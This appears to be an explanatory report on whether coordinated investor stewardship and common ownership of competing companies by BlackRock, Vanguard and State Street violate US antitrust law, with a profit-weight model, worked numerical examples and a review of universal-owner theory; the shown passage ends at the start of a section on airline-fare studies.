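# Antitrust and common-ownership objections to coordinated investor stewardship

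## How large investors hold competing companies, and which antitrust rules apply

Coordinated investor stewardship means that several investors jointly use votes, meetings and public statements to influence the companies whose shares they hold. Large investors usually hold shares in many companies that compete with each other, which raises the question of when pressing those rivals in the same direction breaks antitrust law. In November 2024 Texas and other states brought this question to federal court by suing the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over their stakes in coal producers. The same question would arise if investors jointly pressed the companies that train the most capable AI models to adopt common safety standards. The main rules are two American statutes, the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914, which Congress passed long before index funds existed.

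### Index funds and their votes

An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's market value. The best-known list, the S&P 500, covers about 500 large American companies, including Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, Visa and Mastercard, and several airlines that fly the same routes. A fund that tracks the list holds shares in all of them, and its manager cannot sell the PepsiCo shares just because Coca-Cola looks like a better investment. Economists and lawyers use the terms common ownership and horizontal shareholding when the same investors hold shares in two or more competing companies. For an index fund, this is a by-product of diversification.

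Index funds are cheap to run because nobody has to research the companies, and the cost per dollar invested falls as a fund grows. The biggest managers can therefore charge the lowest fees, which attracts more money. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), the legal scholars Bebchuk and Hirst attributed the industry's heavy concentration to structural causes like these. They found that the three largest index fund managers had almost quadrupled their combined stake in S&P 500 companies, and they expected the three to eventually dominate voting at most large listed companies.

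Savers own a piece of the fund and the fund owns the shares, but the manager casts the votes that come with them. Each of the three managers employs stewardship staff who write voting guidelines and apply them across thousands of companies. Some funds now let savers choose among a few ready-made voting policies, though the manager generally still decides for those who don't choose. Nearly all of the gains and losses go to savers. The manager earns a fee, often a small fraction of one percent of assets, so it has little financial stake in any single company's profit even where it controls a large block of votes.

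BlackRock managed $15.49 trillion at the end of September 2026, up from $13.46 trillion a year earlier, according to Reuters' *BlackRock profit jumps as resilient markets lift fees* (2026). That total includes bonds and private investments as well as shares. Recent figures for American shares alone are rougher. *$15.8 Trillion*, one person's self-published tally of the managers' filings for the end of 2025, gives Vanguard about $6.9 trillion, BlackRock $5.5 trillion and State Street $3.4 trillion, together about a quarter of the American stock market and 20 to 25% of most S&P 500 companies. The tally is reliable for little more than an order of magnitude, but it is reasonably consistent with the stakes in the coal case. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas recorded combined holdings of roughly 25 to 34%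 in seven of nine coal companies, and about 8 and 11% in the other two.

Ownership varies considerably around these averages. The asset manager Dimensional, in *Have Index Funds Built the Giants?*, found that in April 2026 index funds of all kinds owned a smaller share of the ten largest American companies than of other large ones. One possible reason, Dimensional suggests, is that founders and other insiders hold more of the largest companies. But because many small shareholders never vote, a manager with 8% of a company's shares accounts for more than 8% of the votes cast.

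### The tools of stewardship

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint and supervise its executives, and most of an investor's influence comes from that vote. Even when a director has no rival, an investor can show displeasure by voting against the director or withholding its vote. *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021), a case study from New York University's business school, records that BlackRock and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS both voted against Exxon's nominees in 2020. A year later Engine No. 1, a small activist hedge fund, put up rival candidates and argued that Exxon had to prepare for the energy transition. Prentice and Kerber (2026), in *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group*, report that all three managers backed some of these candidates. Engine No. 1 won three seats, which it could hardly have done with its own shares alone.

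Shareholders can also put a proposal to the annual meeting, usually as a request that does not bind the board. In 2017 BlackRock and Vanguard supported one that asked Exxon to assess and disclose its climate-related risks. Federal Rule 14a-8 governs when a company must include such proposals in the voting papers it sends out. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, proposed abolishing the rule. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine when a company must include a proposal, according to the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026).

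Large investors do much of their stewardship in private meetings with directors and executives, which they call engagement. They also publish letters that reach many companies at once. In his 2022 annual letter to chief executives, Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, asked companies for short-, medium- and long-term targets for cutting greenhouse gases. In its January 2020 letter, State Street told boards that its score for their environmental, social and governance record would soon matter about as much as their credit rating, and that it would vote against directors of companies that scored badly. An investor can publish such a letter without contacting any other investor, but the letter still lets every other investor, and every company in the industry, know what it wants.

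Joint initiatives go further, because investors sign up to a common aim. Members of Climate Action 100+, founded to press the largest corporate emitters, undertook to seek emission cuts, board accountability for climate risk and fuller disclosure. The initiative also flagged important votes to its members. PRI's *Report on Scenario Analysis (climate related audit) at EXXONMOBIL CORPORATION*, a page on the investor network's platform for shareholder campaigns, shows that Climate Action 100+, which then had 545 investors with $54 trillion in assets, flagged one proposal at Exxon for support. Signatories of the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) committed to a stewardship strategy with "a clear escalation and voting policy" consistent with net zero emissions by 2050.

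BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard all joined NZAM in 2021. BlackRock and State Street had joined Climate Action 100+ in 2020. According to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026), State Street left Climate Action 100+ in early 2024, when BlackRock largely stepped back, citing legal considerations. Vanguard never joined that group, and in 2022 it became the first of the three to quit a separate industry climate alliance.

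Securities law also limits these tools. An investor with more than 5% of a company may report its stake on a short form, Schedule 13G, if it does not intend to influence control. Otherwise it must file the much more burdensome Schedule 13D, which is costly for a manager that holds more than 5% of hundreds of companies. In February 2025 the SEC narrowed its interpretation of who qualifies for the short form, and BlackRock and Vanguard cut back their company meetings for a time. In September 2026 it clarified that routine engagement does not disqualify a manager. The following month it ended a roughly year-long investigation of Climate Action 100+ and the Exxon vote without charges. Almazora reports that the SEC also warned that membership in a body set up to change or influence control of a particular company could count against a manager's right to the short form. A manager's 13G status does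 not determine whether it has harmed competition or can face an antitrust suit.

### Common ownership and owning a rival

People often confuse common ownership with a company buying shares in its own competitor, which is an older practice and easier to analyse. In 1998 the Justice Department sued to undo Northwest Airlines' purchase of a controlling block of votes in Continental, a rival airline. Northwest's executives, who set its fares, would have known that Northwest itself gained whenever Continental did well. That gave them a direct reason to compete less hard with Continental, and voting control gave them a means of making Continental compete less hard with Northwest.

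Under common ownership, the same outside shareholders own stakes in competing airlines, but the airlines own no part of each other. The shareholders don't set fares. For common ownership to affect prices, managers must know that their shareholders also own competitors and care enough about those shareholders' wider interests to act on them, or the shareholders must press them to. Each of these steps can be disputed, unlike Northwest's motive.

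### Section 1: agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A plaintiff has to show an agreement, a resulting restraint of trade, and a particular market in which the restraint operates. The agreement can be tacit, but companies or investors that independently reach the same decision do not violate Section 1, even if the result looks like a conspiracy.

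Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the statute as covering only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways. The per se rule covers agreements that nearly always raise prices or cut output, such as rival producers agreeing to produce less. Once the plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants lose, and they may not argue that its effects were harmless. Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims* describes a current case in which consumers, businesses and local governments accuse American oil companies of conspiring to slow shale production and push up prices. A federal judge in New Mexico has let the core of the claims go ahead.

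Everything else falls under the rule of reason, which is the usual test. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition, either directly, through higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirectly, through the defendants' market power and some evidence that the restraint harms competition. The defendants may then point to benefits to competition, and the plaintiff may reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefits by less restrictive means. For example, in an older case, a manufacturer sued the American Petroleum Institute, a trade body that licensed its logo to makers of oilfield equipment that met its quality standards. A federal appeals court refused to apply the per se rule because manufacturers could still sell equipment without the logo and customers could still buy it.

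Only benefits to competition count in an agreement's favor. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, drawing on Supreme Court decisions, stressed that a good social purpose does not excuse an otherwise unlawful restraint. Investors who have agreed to press for lower output therefore cannot win by proving that the world would be better off with less of the product. Still, the per se rule fits their agreement poorly because the investors are not themselves the producers. The same court applied the rule of reason to the agreement because it lacked experience with anything similar.

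### Section 7: shareholdings

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, best known as the American merger statute, covers buying "any part" of another company's stock. It prohibits an acquisition that may substantially reduce competition, whether through the purchase itself or through the way the owner then uses the shares, for instance by voting them or granting proxies (authority for someone else to vote them at a meeting). Congress used the word "may" because it wanted to stop harm before it occurred, so a plaintiff needs to show only that a substantial loss of competition is reasonably likely. One investor can violate Section 7 without an agreement with anyone else.

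Since 1914, Section 7 has had an exception that appears to fit index funds. It covers people who buy stock solely for investment and do not use it, by voting or otherwise, to bring about or attempt a substantial lessening of competition. Under a 1957 Supreme Court ruling, an investor must keep meeting the second condition for as long as it holds the shares. The practical dispute is over what counts as using them to lessen competition. In a May 2025 press release about its first formal court statement on common shareholdings, the Justice Department said that the law protects most index investing and ordinary advocacy on corporate governance, but not the use of shares in competitors to encourage market-wide cuts in output. Much stewardship falls somewhere between ordinary governance advocacy and encouraging such cuts.

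Article 101 of the EU treaty and Chapter I of Britain's Competition Act 1998 are close counterparts to Section 1. European and British law differ more from American law on shareholdings. EU merger control applies to purchases that confer control of a company, which an index fund's stake of 5 or 8% almost never does. Britain's "material influence" test covers smaller stakes, but still only ones well above the usual index fund holding.

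### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can both sue to stop a violation or to force the sale of shares. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges under Section 1, and in practice it reserves them for secret, per se illegal cartels. State attorneys general can sue for their state's losses and on behalf of its residents (*parens patriae*). In the coal case, the states asked for damages, court orders, civil penalties and restitution, partly under their own antitrust and consumer laws.

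Private parties can also sue, and their claims may be the most alarming ones for a large investor. A person or business whose property is injured by an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss plus legal fees. Every member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, including members who did little. An asset manager that earns a few hundredths of a percent on an index fund gains almost nothing from a successful campaign at one company, but the damages for an unlawful campaign could be enormous. This imbalance can lead a cautious firm to leave an initiative before any court has found it unlawful.

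### Two separate objections

Critics of coordinated stewardship run together two arguments that need different evidence and lead to different remedies.

The ownership objection is that common ownership softens competition without any agreement. Suppose an investor holds 10% of each of two airlines. One cuts its fares and earns an extra $20 million, while the other loses $30 million. A shareholder in only the first airline gains, but the investor with 10% of both is $1 million poorer and would have preferred that nobody cut fares. If executives run their companies in the interest of shareholders like that investor, prices may drift upward even if nobody discusses them. Economists test this argument about incentives with data on prices and holdings. It fits most naturally under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, and the obvious remedies are for investors to hold less or vote less.

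The collusion objection is to investors acting together. Critics say that when several investors sign a common commitment and then press a whole industry toward it, they have made an agreement among themselves, and perhaps organised one among the companies too. This is a Section 1 claim. It depends on evidence from letters, pledges, meetings and votes, and the remedy is to stop coordinating.

Either objection can hold without the other. A single manager that owns a tenth of every airline and never speaks to another investor is open only to the ownership objection. Twenty pension funds with negligible stakes that agree to demand the same production cut from every company in an industry are open to the collusion objection, which barely depends on the size of their shareholdings. The two overlap somewhat in law, since Section 7 also covers the use of shares, and a plaintiff can cite the same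 votes under both statutes. But investors cannot rebut an allegation that they made an agreement by showing that the case on incentives is weak, and proving the agreement would not show that index funds raise prices merely by holding shares in competing companies.

The ownership objection began in economic theory. In a 1984 working paper, *Financial Transaction Costs and Industrial Performance*, Julio Rotemberg, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reasoned that as it becomes cheaper to spread money over many companies, shareholders come to own whole industries, and companies that serve their shareholders faithfully will compete less hard. Few people outside the field took much notice for about thirty years. Then a study of airline fares appeared to find the effect in real prices. In 2016 the Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge argued in *Horizontal Shareholding*, an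 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, that Section 7 already prohibited holdings in competing companies where they were likely to raise prices.

The collusion objection now made against climate stewardship owes more to politics. Prentice and Kerber date the harshest criticism to the Exxon vote of 2021, after which Republican politicians, often from energy-producing states, began to say that asset managers' environmental positions could violate antitrust law. Almazora reports that a Republican-led congressional committee found in 2024 that BlackRock and State Street had initially hesitated to join Climate Action 100+, partly over antitrust concerns.

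## How shared owners could weaken competition, and why the same logic can reduce harm to society

The ownership objection depends on what a company's manager is trying to maximise. Most economics textbooks assume it is the company's own profit, but that does not suit shareholders who also own competitors, like the investor with 10% of two airlines. In 1986 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop worked out how the ownership of a joint venture changes the incentive to compete. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, built a general framework for partial stakes in competitors, based on how economists analyse mergers. Most later research on common ownership uses this framework.

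### What the manager maximises

Suppose investor i owns a fraction βᵢⱼ of company j and receives that fraction of its profit. The investor's income from the industry is the sum of what it receives from all the companies. Shareholders with different portfolios want different things, so the manager of company j has to balance their interests. In the model, the manager maximises the sum of all investors' incomes, each multiplied by a control weight, γᵢⱼ, which represents how much influence investor i has over company j.

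In that total, company j's own profit appears multiplied by Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ, and the profit of a competitor k appears multiplied by Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ. Dividing everything by the first of these sums leaves company j's own profit with a weight of one and gives the competitor's profit the weight

λⱼₖ = Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ / Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ

This is the profit weight, lambda. The top of the fraction is large when investors who have a say in company j also own a lot of company k. The bottom measures how concentrated company j's ownership is. A manager with a lambda of zero ignores the competitor's profit. With a lambda of one, the manager values a dollar earned by the competitor as highly as a dollar earned by their own company, as if the two had merged.

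Researchers can look up most of the ownership fractions, but they cannot observe the control weights. They usually assume proportional control, under which an investor with 10% of the votes has 10% of the say. O'Brien, who helped build the model, writes in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) that it is still unsettled how ownership translates into control.

### From profit weights to prices

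To get from lambda to prices, economists need a theory of how companies compete. The simplest is Cournot competition, in which each company chooses how much to produce and the price then settles at whatever level sells the total. Producing one more unit earns a company the price minus the cost, P − cⱼ. It also pushes the market price down slightly on every unit that anyone sells. A manager with a lambda of zero counts that loss only on the company's own units, while a manager with a positive lambda also counts part of the loss on competitors' units. The manager stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

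P − cⱼ = −P′(Q) × (qⱼ + Σₖ≠ⱼ λⱼₖqₖ)

Here Q is total output, qⱼ is company j's output, and P′(Q) is the (negative) change in price from one more unit. Dividing both sides by the price gives the company's markup:

(P − cⱼ) / P = (sⱼ + Σₖ≠ⱼ λⱼₖsₖ) / ε

where sⱼ is company j's market share and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The last step is to multiply each company's markup by its market share and add up across the industry:

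Σⱼ sⱼ(P − cⱼ) / P = (HHI + MHHI delta) / ε

MHHI delta = Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ λⱼₖsⱼsₖ

The left side is the industry's average markup. Without common ownership, the markup depends only on demand and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares that competition authorities have long used to measure concentration. Common ownership adds a second term, the modified HHI (MHHI) delta. Authorities usually measure shares in percentages, which multiplies both indices by 10,000. A monopoly then has an HHI of 10,000, and a market split equally between two companies has an HHI of 5,000.

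The equation describes a market's equilibrium but does not establish what caused it. Both indices depend on market shares, and a company's costs or the popularity of its product can change both its market share and its price. O'Brien and Waehrer (2017) warn in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* that prices and the modified index can therefore move together even where common ownership has no effect.

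### An example with two companies

Two companies make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit and face the demand curve P = 100 − Q. If each maximizes its own profit plus λ times the other's, the first company's output satisfies 90 − 2q₁ − (1 + λ)q₂ = 0. Since the companies are identical, each produces 90/(3 + λ).

| Profit weight | Output of each company | Total output | Price | Joint profit | MHHI delta |
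|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25.71 | 51.43 | 48.57 | 1,984 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 5,000 |

When lambda is one, the two companies together produce exactly as much as a monopolist would, even though each has its own manager and they have made no agreement.

Shareholders disagree when only one company cuts its output. Suppose both companies start at 30 units, then the first cuts its output to 22.5 and the second changes nothing. The price rises to 47.50. The first company's profit falls from 900 to about 844, while the second company's rises from 900 to 1,125. An investor with 25% of only the first company loses about 14, but an investor with 25% of both gains about 42.

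If both companies cut to 22.5, however, each earns about 1,013 and both investors are better off. Hemphill and Kahan (2020), two law professors at New York University, treat this difference as fundamental in *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*. They separate actions that put common owners in conflict with other shareholders from actions, such as forming a cartel, on which all shareholders would agree. Lambda measures only the conflict. A cartel would serve every shareholder, including those who own a single company, so a theory of investors organising cartels would have to explain why a common owner can do so better than the companies' own managers or consultants. The model therefore gives considerable support to the ownership objection and very little to the collusion objection.

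### Why small shareholders drop out

The example so far has taken lambda as given. Suppose one investor holds 25% of each company, a second holds 25% of the first company only, a third holds 25% of the second company only, and thousands of small shareholders own the rest. Under proportional control, the common owner contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to the top of the fraction for the first company. The bottom is 0.0625 for the common owner plus 0.0625 for the second investor. The small shareholders add almost nothing, because the formula multiplies each one's tiny stake by a tiny control weight. Lambda is therefore 0.0625/0.125, or 0.5, and the price is 48.57.

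Suppose the undiversified investors sell their shares to thousands of small shareholders who also each own only one of the companies. The common owner still has 25% of each company, and the other 75% belongs to people who all want their company to compete as hard as it profitably can. Yet the bottom of the fraction falls to about 0.0625, lambda rises to one, and the price rises to the monopoly level of 55.

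The common owner does not even need 25%. If it holds 1% of each company and a million equal shareholders hold the other 99%, lambda is still about 0.99. Brito, Elhauge and colleagues (2023) note in *Modelling the objective function of managers in the presence of overlapping shareholding* that other economists have called such cases "pathological scenarios". A manager who served a 1% shareholder against the wishes of the holders of the other 99% would presumably risk losing their job.

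It seems unlikely that the manager would give the small shareholders no weight. Many small shareholders never vote, which makes the result somewhat plausible, but if even half of those in the example voted, they would cast 37.5% of the company's votes, compared with the common owner's 25%.

Brito and colleagues propose a different formula that gives a common owner all the weight only if it has full control. It is based on a model in which shareholders elect the manager. Applying both formulas to the companies in the S&P 500, they found that the standard one can overstate profit weights, particularly under proportional control. Vravosinos (2025), in *Corporate control under common ownership*, shows that their formula amounts to giving every shareholder of a company equal control, so that someone with ten shares has as much say as an investor with a quarter of the company. In the example, equal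 control would make lambda 0.25 and the price 44.62, whether or not the undiversified investors sell. The same common holdings can therefore lead to a price of 44.62 or 55, depending on an assumption about control that nobody has been able to test directly.

Vravosinos suggests modeling a company's decisions as the outcome of bargaining among its shareholders. Small shareholders can then have some collective influence without large ones losing all of theirs, and an investor's influence can depend on how much it has at stake in competitors. This seems more realistic than either formula, though researchers would have more to estimate.

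Investors may also change their stakes in response to the incentives in the model. In another two-company Cournot model, Hemphill and Kahan (2023) let an investor choose its stakes knowing how they will affect the companies' behaviour. They found that a large common owner and a large undiversified owner would both value an extra share more than a small shareholder does, so both would want to buy the small shareholders out. If that is right, the extreme case of one large common owner among tiny shareholders may not last, because an undiversified investor would have a reason to buy back in.

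### How an investor could influence a manager

A lambda of 0.5 has no effect on prices unless something makes the manager act on it. The Sling, a competition policy commentary website, considered the lack of an explanation for this perhaps more damaging to the theory than the criticism of its statistics. Elhauge replied in *The Causal Mechanisms of Horizontal Shareholding* (2019) that there was already ample evidence that common shareholders influence companies, and he objected to critics who wanted definitive proof of the mechanism before anyone acted. Hemphill and Kahan, whom he considered the most thoughtful of those critics, examined the possible mechanisms one at a time.

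Voting is the most obvious way for shared owners to influence competition, but shareholders vote on directors, pay and mergers, never on prices. Most director elections are uncontested, and Hemphill and Kahan found no evidence that the outside candidates in them stand for a particular competitive strategy. Some evidence suggests that funds consider their other holdings when they vote on mergers. In research that Hemphill and Kahan cite, mutual funds that owned part of the target were more likely to support deals that lost money for the buyer. But a merger vote is a single, clear decision, whereas a pricing strategy consists of thousands of decisions that shareholders don't see. A contested election like the one at Exxon in 2021 falls between the two, since it can offer shareholders a choice of business strategies.

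Common owners could also use executive pay to weaken competition less visibly. An investor might support pay that depends less on profit, or not ask for more performance pay, and so let managers have an easier life. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". But a manager with little reason to fight for customers also has little reason to control costs or close a failing factory, and that loses the common owner money. Hemphill and Kahan allow one exception. Some companies pay executives for doing better than competitors, which rewards them for damaging those competitors. A common owner could oppose that kind of pay and still favour bonuses tied to the company's own results. The effects would take years to appear, so the strategy is a poor fit for actively managed funds, which turned over about half of their holdings in 2011, compared with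 9% for index mutual funds.

Private conversations would let an investor be more precise. It could encourage an airline to cut costs and lower fares on most routes, but discourage fare cuts on routes where the airline competes with another company in the portfolio. To do this, the investor has to work out which fare cuts would hurt it, tell the executives what it wants, give them a reason to comply and check that they have. In a large asset manager, the people who could do these things work in different departments. The analysts who know the industry do not control the votes. The stewardship staff usually do, but they mostly discuss boards, pay and risk oversight, and it would be very strange for them to give instructions about fares on a particular route.

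The managers of individual funds may not want the same thing as the fund company. At the end of 2016, Fidelity's funds and other clients together held 5.5% of Southwest Airlines, 7.6% of JetBlue and 10.7% of Spirit. But the Contrafund, a large Fidelity fund, held 2.0% of Southwest and no other airline shares, so its manager would have opposed anything that hurt Southwest, however much it helped JetBlue and Spirit. Another Fidelity fund owned shares in all three airlines, but its 0.5% stake in Southwest would not have given it much influence there.

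The strategy would involve so many people, some of whom would lose from it, that it ought to leave behind emails, memos and complaints. Hemphill and Kahan had seen no direct evidence of this kind by 2020, and they argued that its absence should increase doubt that investors give such instructions. The inference is reasonable but limited, because some of the evidence would be in internal records that only a government investigation or a lawsuit could uncover.

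In the simplest version of the theory, large diversified shareholders weaken competition by doing nothing. They do not push managers to compete, and no other shareholder is big enough to do so. Hemphill and Kahan point out that small shareholders do not push managers either. Replacing many small shareholders with an index fund would therefore leave the pressure on managers unchanged, yet it would raise MHHI delta. If passivity were the whole explanation, prices should depend on whether firms lack large undiversified owners, not on whether they have common ones.

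They find a variant they call selective omission more convincing. Suppose American competes with Delta on one route and with United on another, and an investor owns shares in American and Delta but not United. Its analysts might suggest that American move to cheaper headquarters and cut fares on the United route, but not mention that a fare cut on the Delta route would also pay. All the advice they give is good for American, so nobody has a reason to object, and it leaves no incriminating evidence. An undiversified owner would have recommended all three changes. The effect on fares depends on how often analysts would otherwise have recommended cuts like the omitted one, and how often airlines would have listened. Managers like Vanguard and State Street, which run mostly index funds and need few analysts, might almost never have recommended them.

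Finally, managers might soften competition without any encouragement. Elhauge has argued that they know which of their leading shareholders also own competitors, and that those shareholders gain when competition weakens. This would leave no trace, so it is difficult to rule out. Hemphill and Kahan doubt that executives see their job as serving their shareholders' other investments. If executives did, researchers should measure the portfolios of the savers who own the funds. Breaking up the large asset managers would also not help, because millions of small but diversified savers would have the same interest in higher industry profits.

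### What the asset manager gains

All of these channels also require an investor that wants to use them. The model assumes that an asset manager receives an owner's full share of the profit, when it actually receives only a small fee. Index funds that invest in shares charged an average of 0.09% of assets in 2016, according to figures cited by Hemphill and Kahan. At that rate, a campaign that added $1 billion to the value of a fund's holdings would bring its manager $900,000 a year. Actively managed funds charged 0.82%, which makes the incentive about nine times as strong but still far weaker than an owner's.

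A manager's fees can fall even when its clients gain overall. The investment firm Primecap held 5.2% of Alaska Air and 6.3% of United at the end of 2016. If it had persuaded United to do something that cost United $500 million and gained Alaska Air $700 million, its clients together would have been about $5 million richer. But Hemphill and Kahan calculate that Primecap's annual fees would have fallen by about $10,000, because most of its Alaska Air shares were in a low-fee fund and nearly half of its United shares were in accounts with higher fees. The clients in those accounts would have lost $9.6 million and could have accused Primecap of breaching its duty to them.

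An asset manager has to weigh such small gains against the risk of an antitrust case and of losing customers. If Vanguard had grown one percentage point a year more slowly, it would have had $56 billion less to manage in 2019. Hemphill and Kahan conclude that selective omission is the only channel both plausible for large asset managers and consistent with the statistical evidence on prices. Their objections are strongest against the idea that index funds give detailed, secret instructions, and weaker when the investors are hedge funds or wealthy individuals, who keep much more of any gain.

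The model also leaves out the rest of the investor's portfolio. Cato Institute's *Calm Down about Common Ownership* disputes that institutional investors benefit when competition in an industry weakens. An index fund that owns all the airlines also owns hotels, consultancies and other companies whose staff fly, and higher fares cost those companies money. In theoretical work by the economists José Azar and Xavier Vives, which Brito and colleagues cite, when the same investors own companies in different industries, each company's expansion tends to help the others, which gives all of them more reason to increase output. A very broad portfolio could therefore push prices down. However, households are also customers, and investors' portfolios don't include their losses.

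### When less output is better

Now suppose that each unit also does harm worth h to people who neither own the companies nor buy from them, for instance by polluting the air. The total benefit to society is what the product is worth to its buyers, minus the cost of making it and the harm it does. With the demand curve and costs above, this comes to 90Q − Q²/2 − hQ, which is highest when total output Q is 90 − h.

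| Total output | Benefit if h = 0 | Benefit if h = 20 | Benefit if h = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (lambda 0) | 3,600 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 51.43 (lambda 0.5) | 3,306 | 2,278 | 735 |
| 45 (lambda 1) | 3,038 | 2,138 | 788 |
| Best possible output | 90 | 70 | 40 |

If the product is harmless, two competing companies already produce too little, and common ownership makes the shortfall worse. The same is true at a harm of 20 per unit, where the best output is 70. Critics of an industry therefore have to show how much damage its product does. In this example, the harm has to exceed 30 per unit before even a small cut in output below 60 is an improvement, and 37.5 before the full cut to the monopoly level is better than competition.

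At a harm of 50, the best output is 40, less than even a monopolist would choose. Weaker competition then benefits society as a whole. When output falls from 60 to 45, buyers lose about 788, but the companies gain 225 and outsiders gain 750. Antitrust law mainly protects buyers, and American courts do not accept benefits to outsiders as a defence.

### Universal owners

Some scholars think diversified investors could deliberately reduce harm to society. Around 2000, James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea of the universal owner, a large pension fund whose holdings are so broad that its returns depend on the economy as a whole. If one company in such a portfolio saves money by polluting, others in the portfolio bear some of the damage through higher insurance premiums, ruined harvests or sick employees. An investor that owns shares in all of them has a financial reason to stop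 the pollution, even if that lowers the polluter's profit.

Madison Condon applied this to climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), arguing that investors with economy-wide portfolios should be willing to accept losses at fossil fuel companies to avoid larger losses elsewhere. Jeffrey Gordon bases his version, which he calls systematic stewardship, on risk. Diversification protects an investor against trouble at a single company but not against a financial crisis or a disrupted climate, which hurts nearly every company at once. Gordon therefore thinks index funds should focus their stewardship on these risks, where they can help their savers in a way that diversification can't.

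In the model, a universal owner wants the manager to count some of the outside harm as well as the competitor's profit. Suppose the harm is 50 per unit and the investor's other holdings bear a tenth of it. Managers who counted that tenth would treat each unit as if it cost 5 more to make. If they otherwise competed as usual, total output would fall from 60 to about 56.7, still far above the best level of 40. Managers of competing companies would have to count 60% of the harm for output to fall to 40.

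If the managers also gave full weight to each other's profits, output would fall to 42.5, which is close to the best level. But weaker competition accounts for 15 of the 17.5 units in that reduction, and the companies would have made that part of the cut even if the product were harmless. Someone who saw only the lower output and higher price could not easily tell whether a universal owner was protecting the climate or a common owner was collecting monopoly profits.

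### Objections to universal ownership

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, expects little progress on climate change from "portfolio primacy", the idea that index funds will look after the value of their whole portfolio. Most of the world's companies, including most carbon emitters, are either private or controlled by a dominant shareholder, so index funds either own no shares in them or cannot outvote that shareholder. If a listed company sells an oil field to a private buyer who keeps pumping, the index fund's portfolio looks cleaner but total emissions do not fall.

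Tallarita also argues that index funds have a limited incentive to curb climate change, because they bear only a fraction of its social cost. Much of the damage falls on people and property outside the stock market. The example above suggests how much this weakens the incentive, since counting a tenth of the harm removed less than a fifth of the excess output.

He also thinks that asset managers face conflicts among their own clients. A firm like BlackRock advises dozens of index funds, and a fund that holds only energy companies would lose from a policy that benefits a fund holding the whole market. In *Fiduciary Deadlock* (2023), Tallarita works through a hypothetical emissions cut at ExxonMobil and finds that the fund manager's duties to each fund and the Exxon executives' duties to Exxon's shareholders conflict. Hemphill and Kahan found the same problem with Primecap's two airlines. Coffee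 (2021) expected decisions made for the good of a whole portfolio to become controversial, and pointed out that undiversified retail investors do not share in the gains at other companies.

In 2024 a Delaware court rejected a Meta shareholder's argument that the company's directors had to run it in the interests of diversified investors. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reads the decision as still allowing directors to consider those interests when they choose a business strategy, as long as shareholders go along with it. That discretion would let directors accept lower profits to pollute less. It does not distinguish this from accepting lower profits to spare a competitor, which is a matter for antitrust law.

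### One kind of influence, two uses

Shared owners can weaken competition or reduce harm to society only if managers sacrifice some of their own company's profit because their shareholders have other investments. If BlackRock can get an oil company to give up profitable drilling for the good of the wider economy, it may also be able to get an airline to give up profitable fare cuts. Anyone who dismisses the airline theory because index funds earn tiny fees and stay out of business strategy also has reason to doubt that those funds will do much about the climate.

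The two cases differ, however, because an investor that wanted higher fares would have to hide it, while one that wants lower emissions can say so publicly and may attract clients by doing so. A public target for a whole industry also avoids most of the practical difficulties that Hemphill and Kahan describe. The investor doesn't need to know about individual routes or prices, it can send the same letter to every company, and outsiders can check whether the companies comply. Asset managers could therefore have real influence over emissions and almost none over fares. But if companies can meet the target only by producing less, it gives the investor an unusually practical way to raise prices, whatever the investor's reasons for setting it.

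Much therefore depends on whether investors ask for less output or for less harm per unit. The two companies in the example cause harm of 50 per unit, and equipment costing 5 per unit could reduce that to 30. If both install it and keep competing, output falls only to 56.7 and the price rises only to 43.33, but the benefit to society rises from 600 to about 1,511, nearly twice the level under the monopoly cut. Neither company would install the equipment alone, because its profit would fall from 900 to about 711 while its competitor's rose to about 1,003. If both install it, each earns about 803. An investor with equal stakes in both companies would still come out ahead if its other holdings would otherwise have borne more than about 15% of the avoided harm, even with the companies competing as hard as before.

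## What studies of airlines, banks and other industries found

Most of the empirical debate over whether managers give weight to competitors' profits has been about airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) reported in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* that fares on American routes rose when the airlines flying them came to have more owners in common. Theirs was the first study to link common ownership to the price of a product, and much of the later research was an attempt to confirm, refute or improve on their result.

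### Airline fares

Airlines suit this research because each route is a separate market with its own competitors, and the Department of Transportation publishes a 10% sample of tickets every quarter. The 2017 working-paper version of *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* uses tickets from 2001 to 2014 and leaves out routes with fewer than 20 passengers a day. That left more than a million observations, each one airline's average fare on one route in one quarter. The paper takes shareholdings mainly from the reports that large investors file with the SEC, and ignores stakes below 0.5%.

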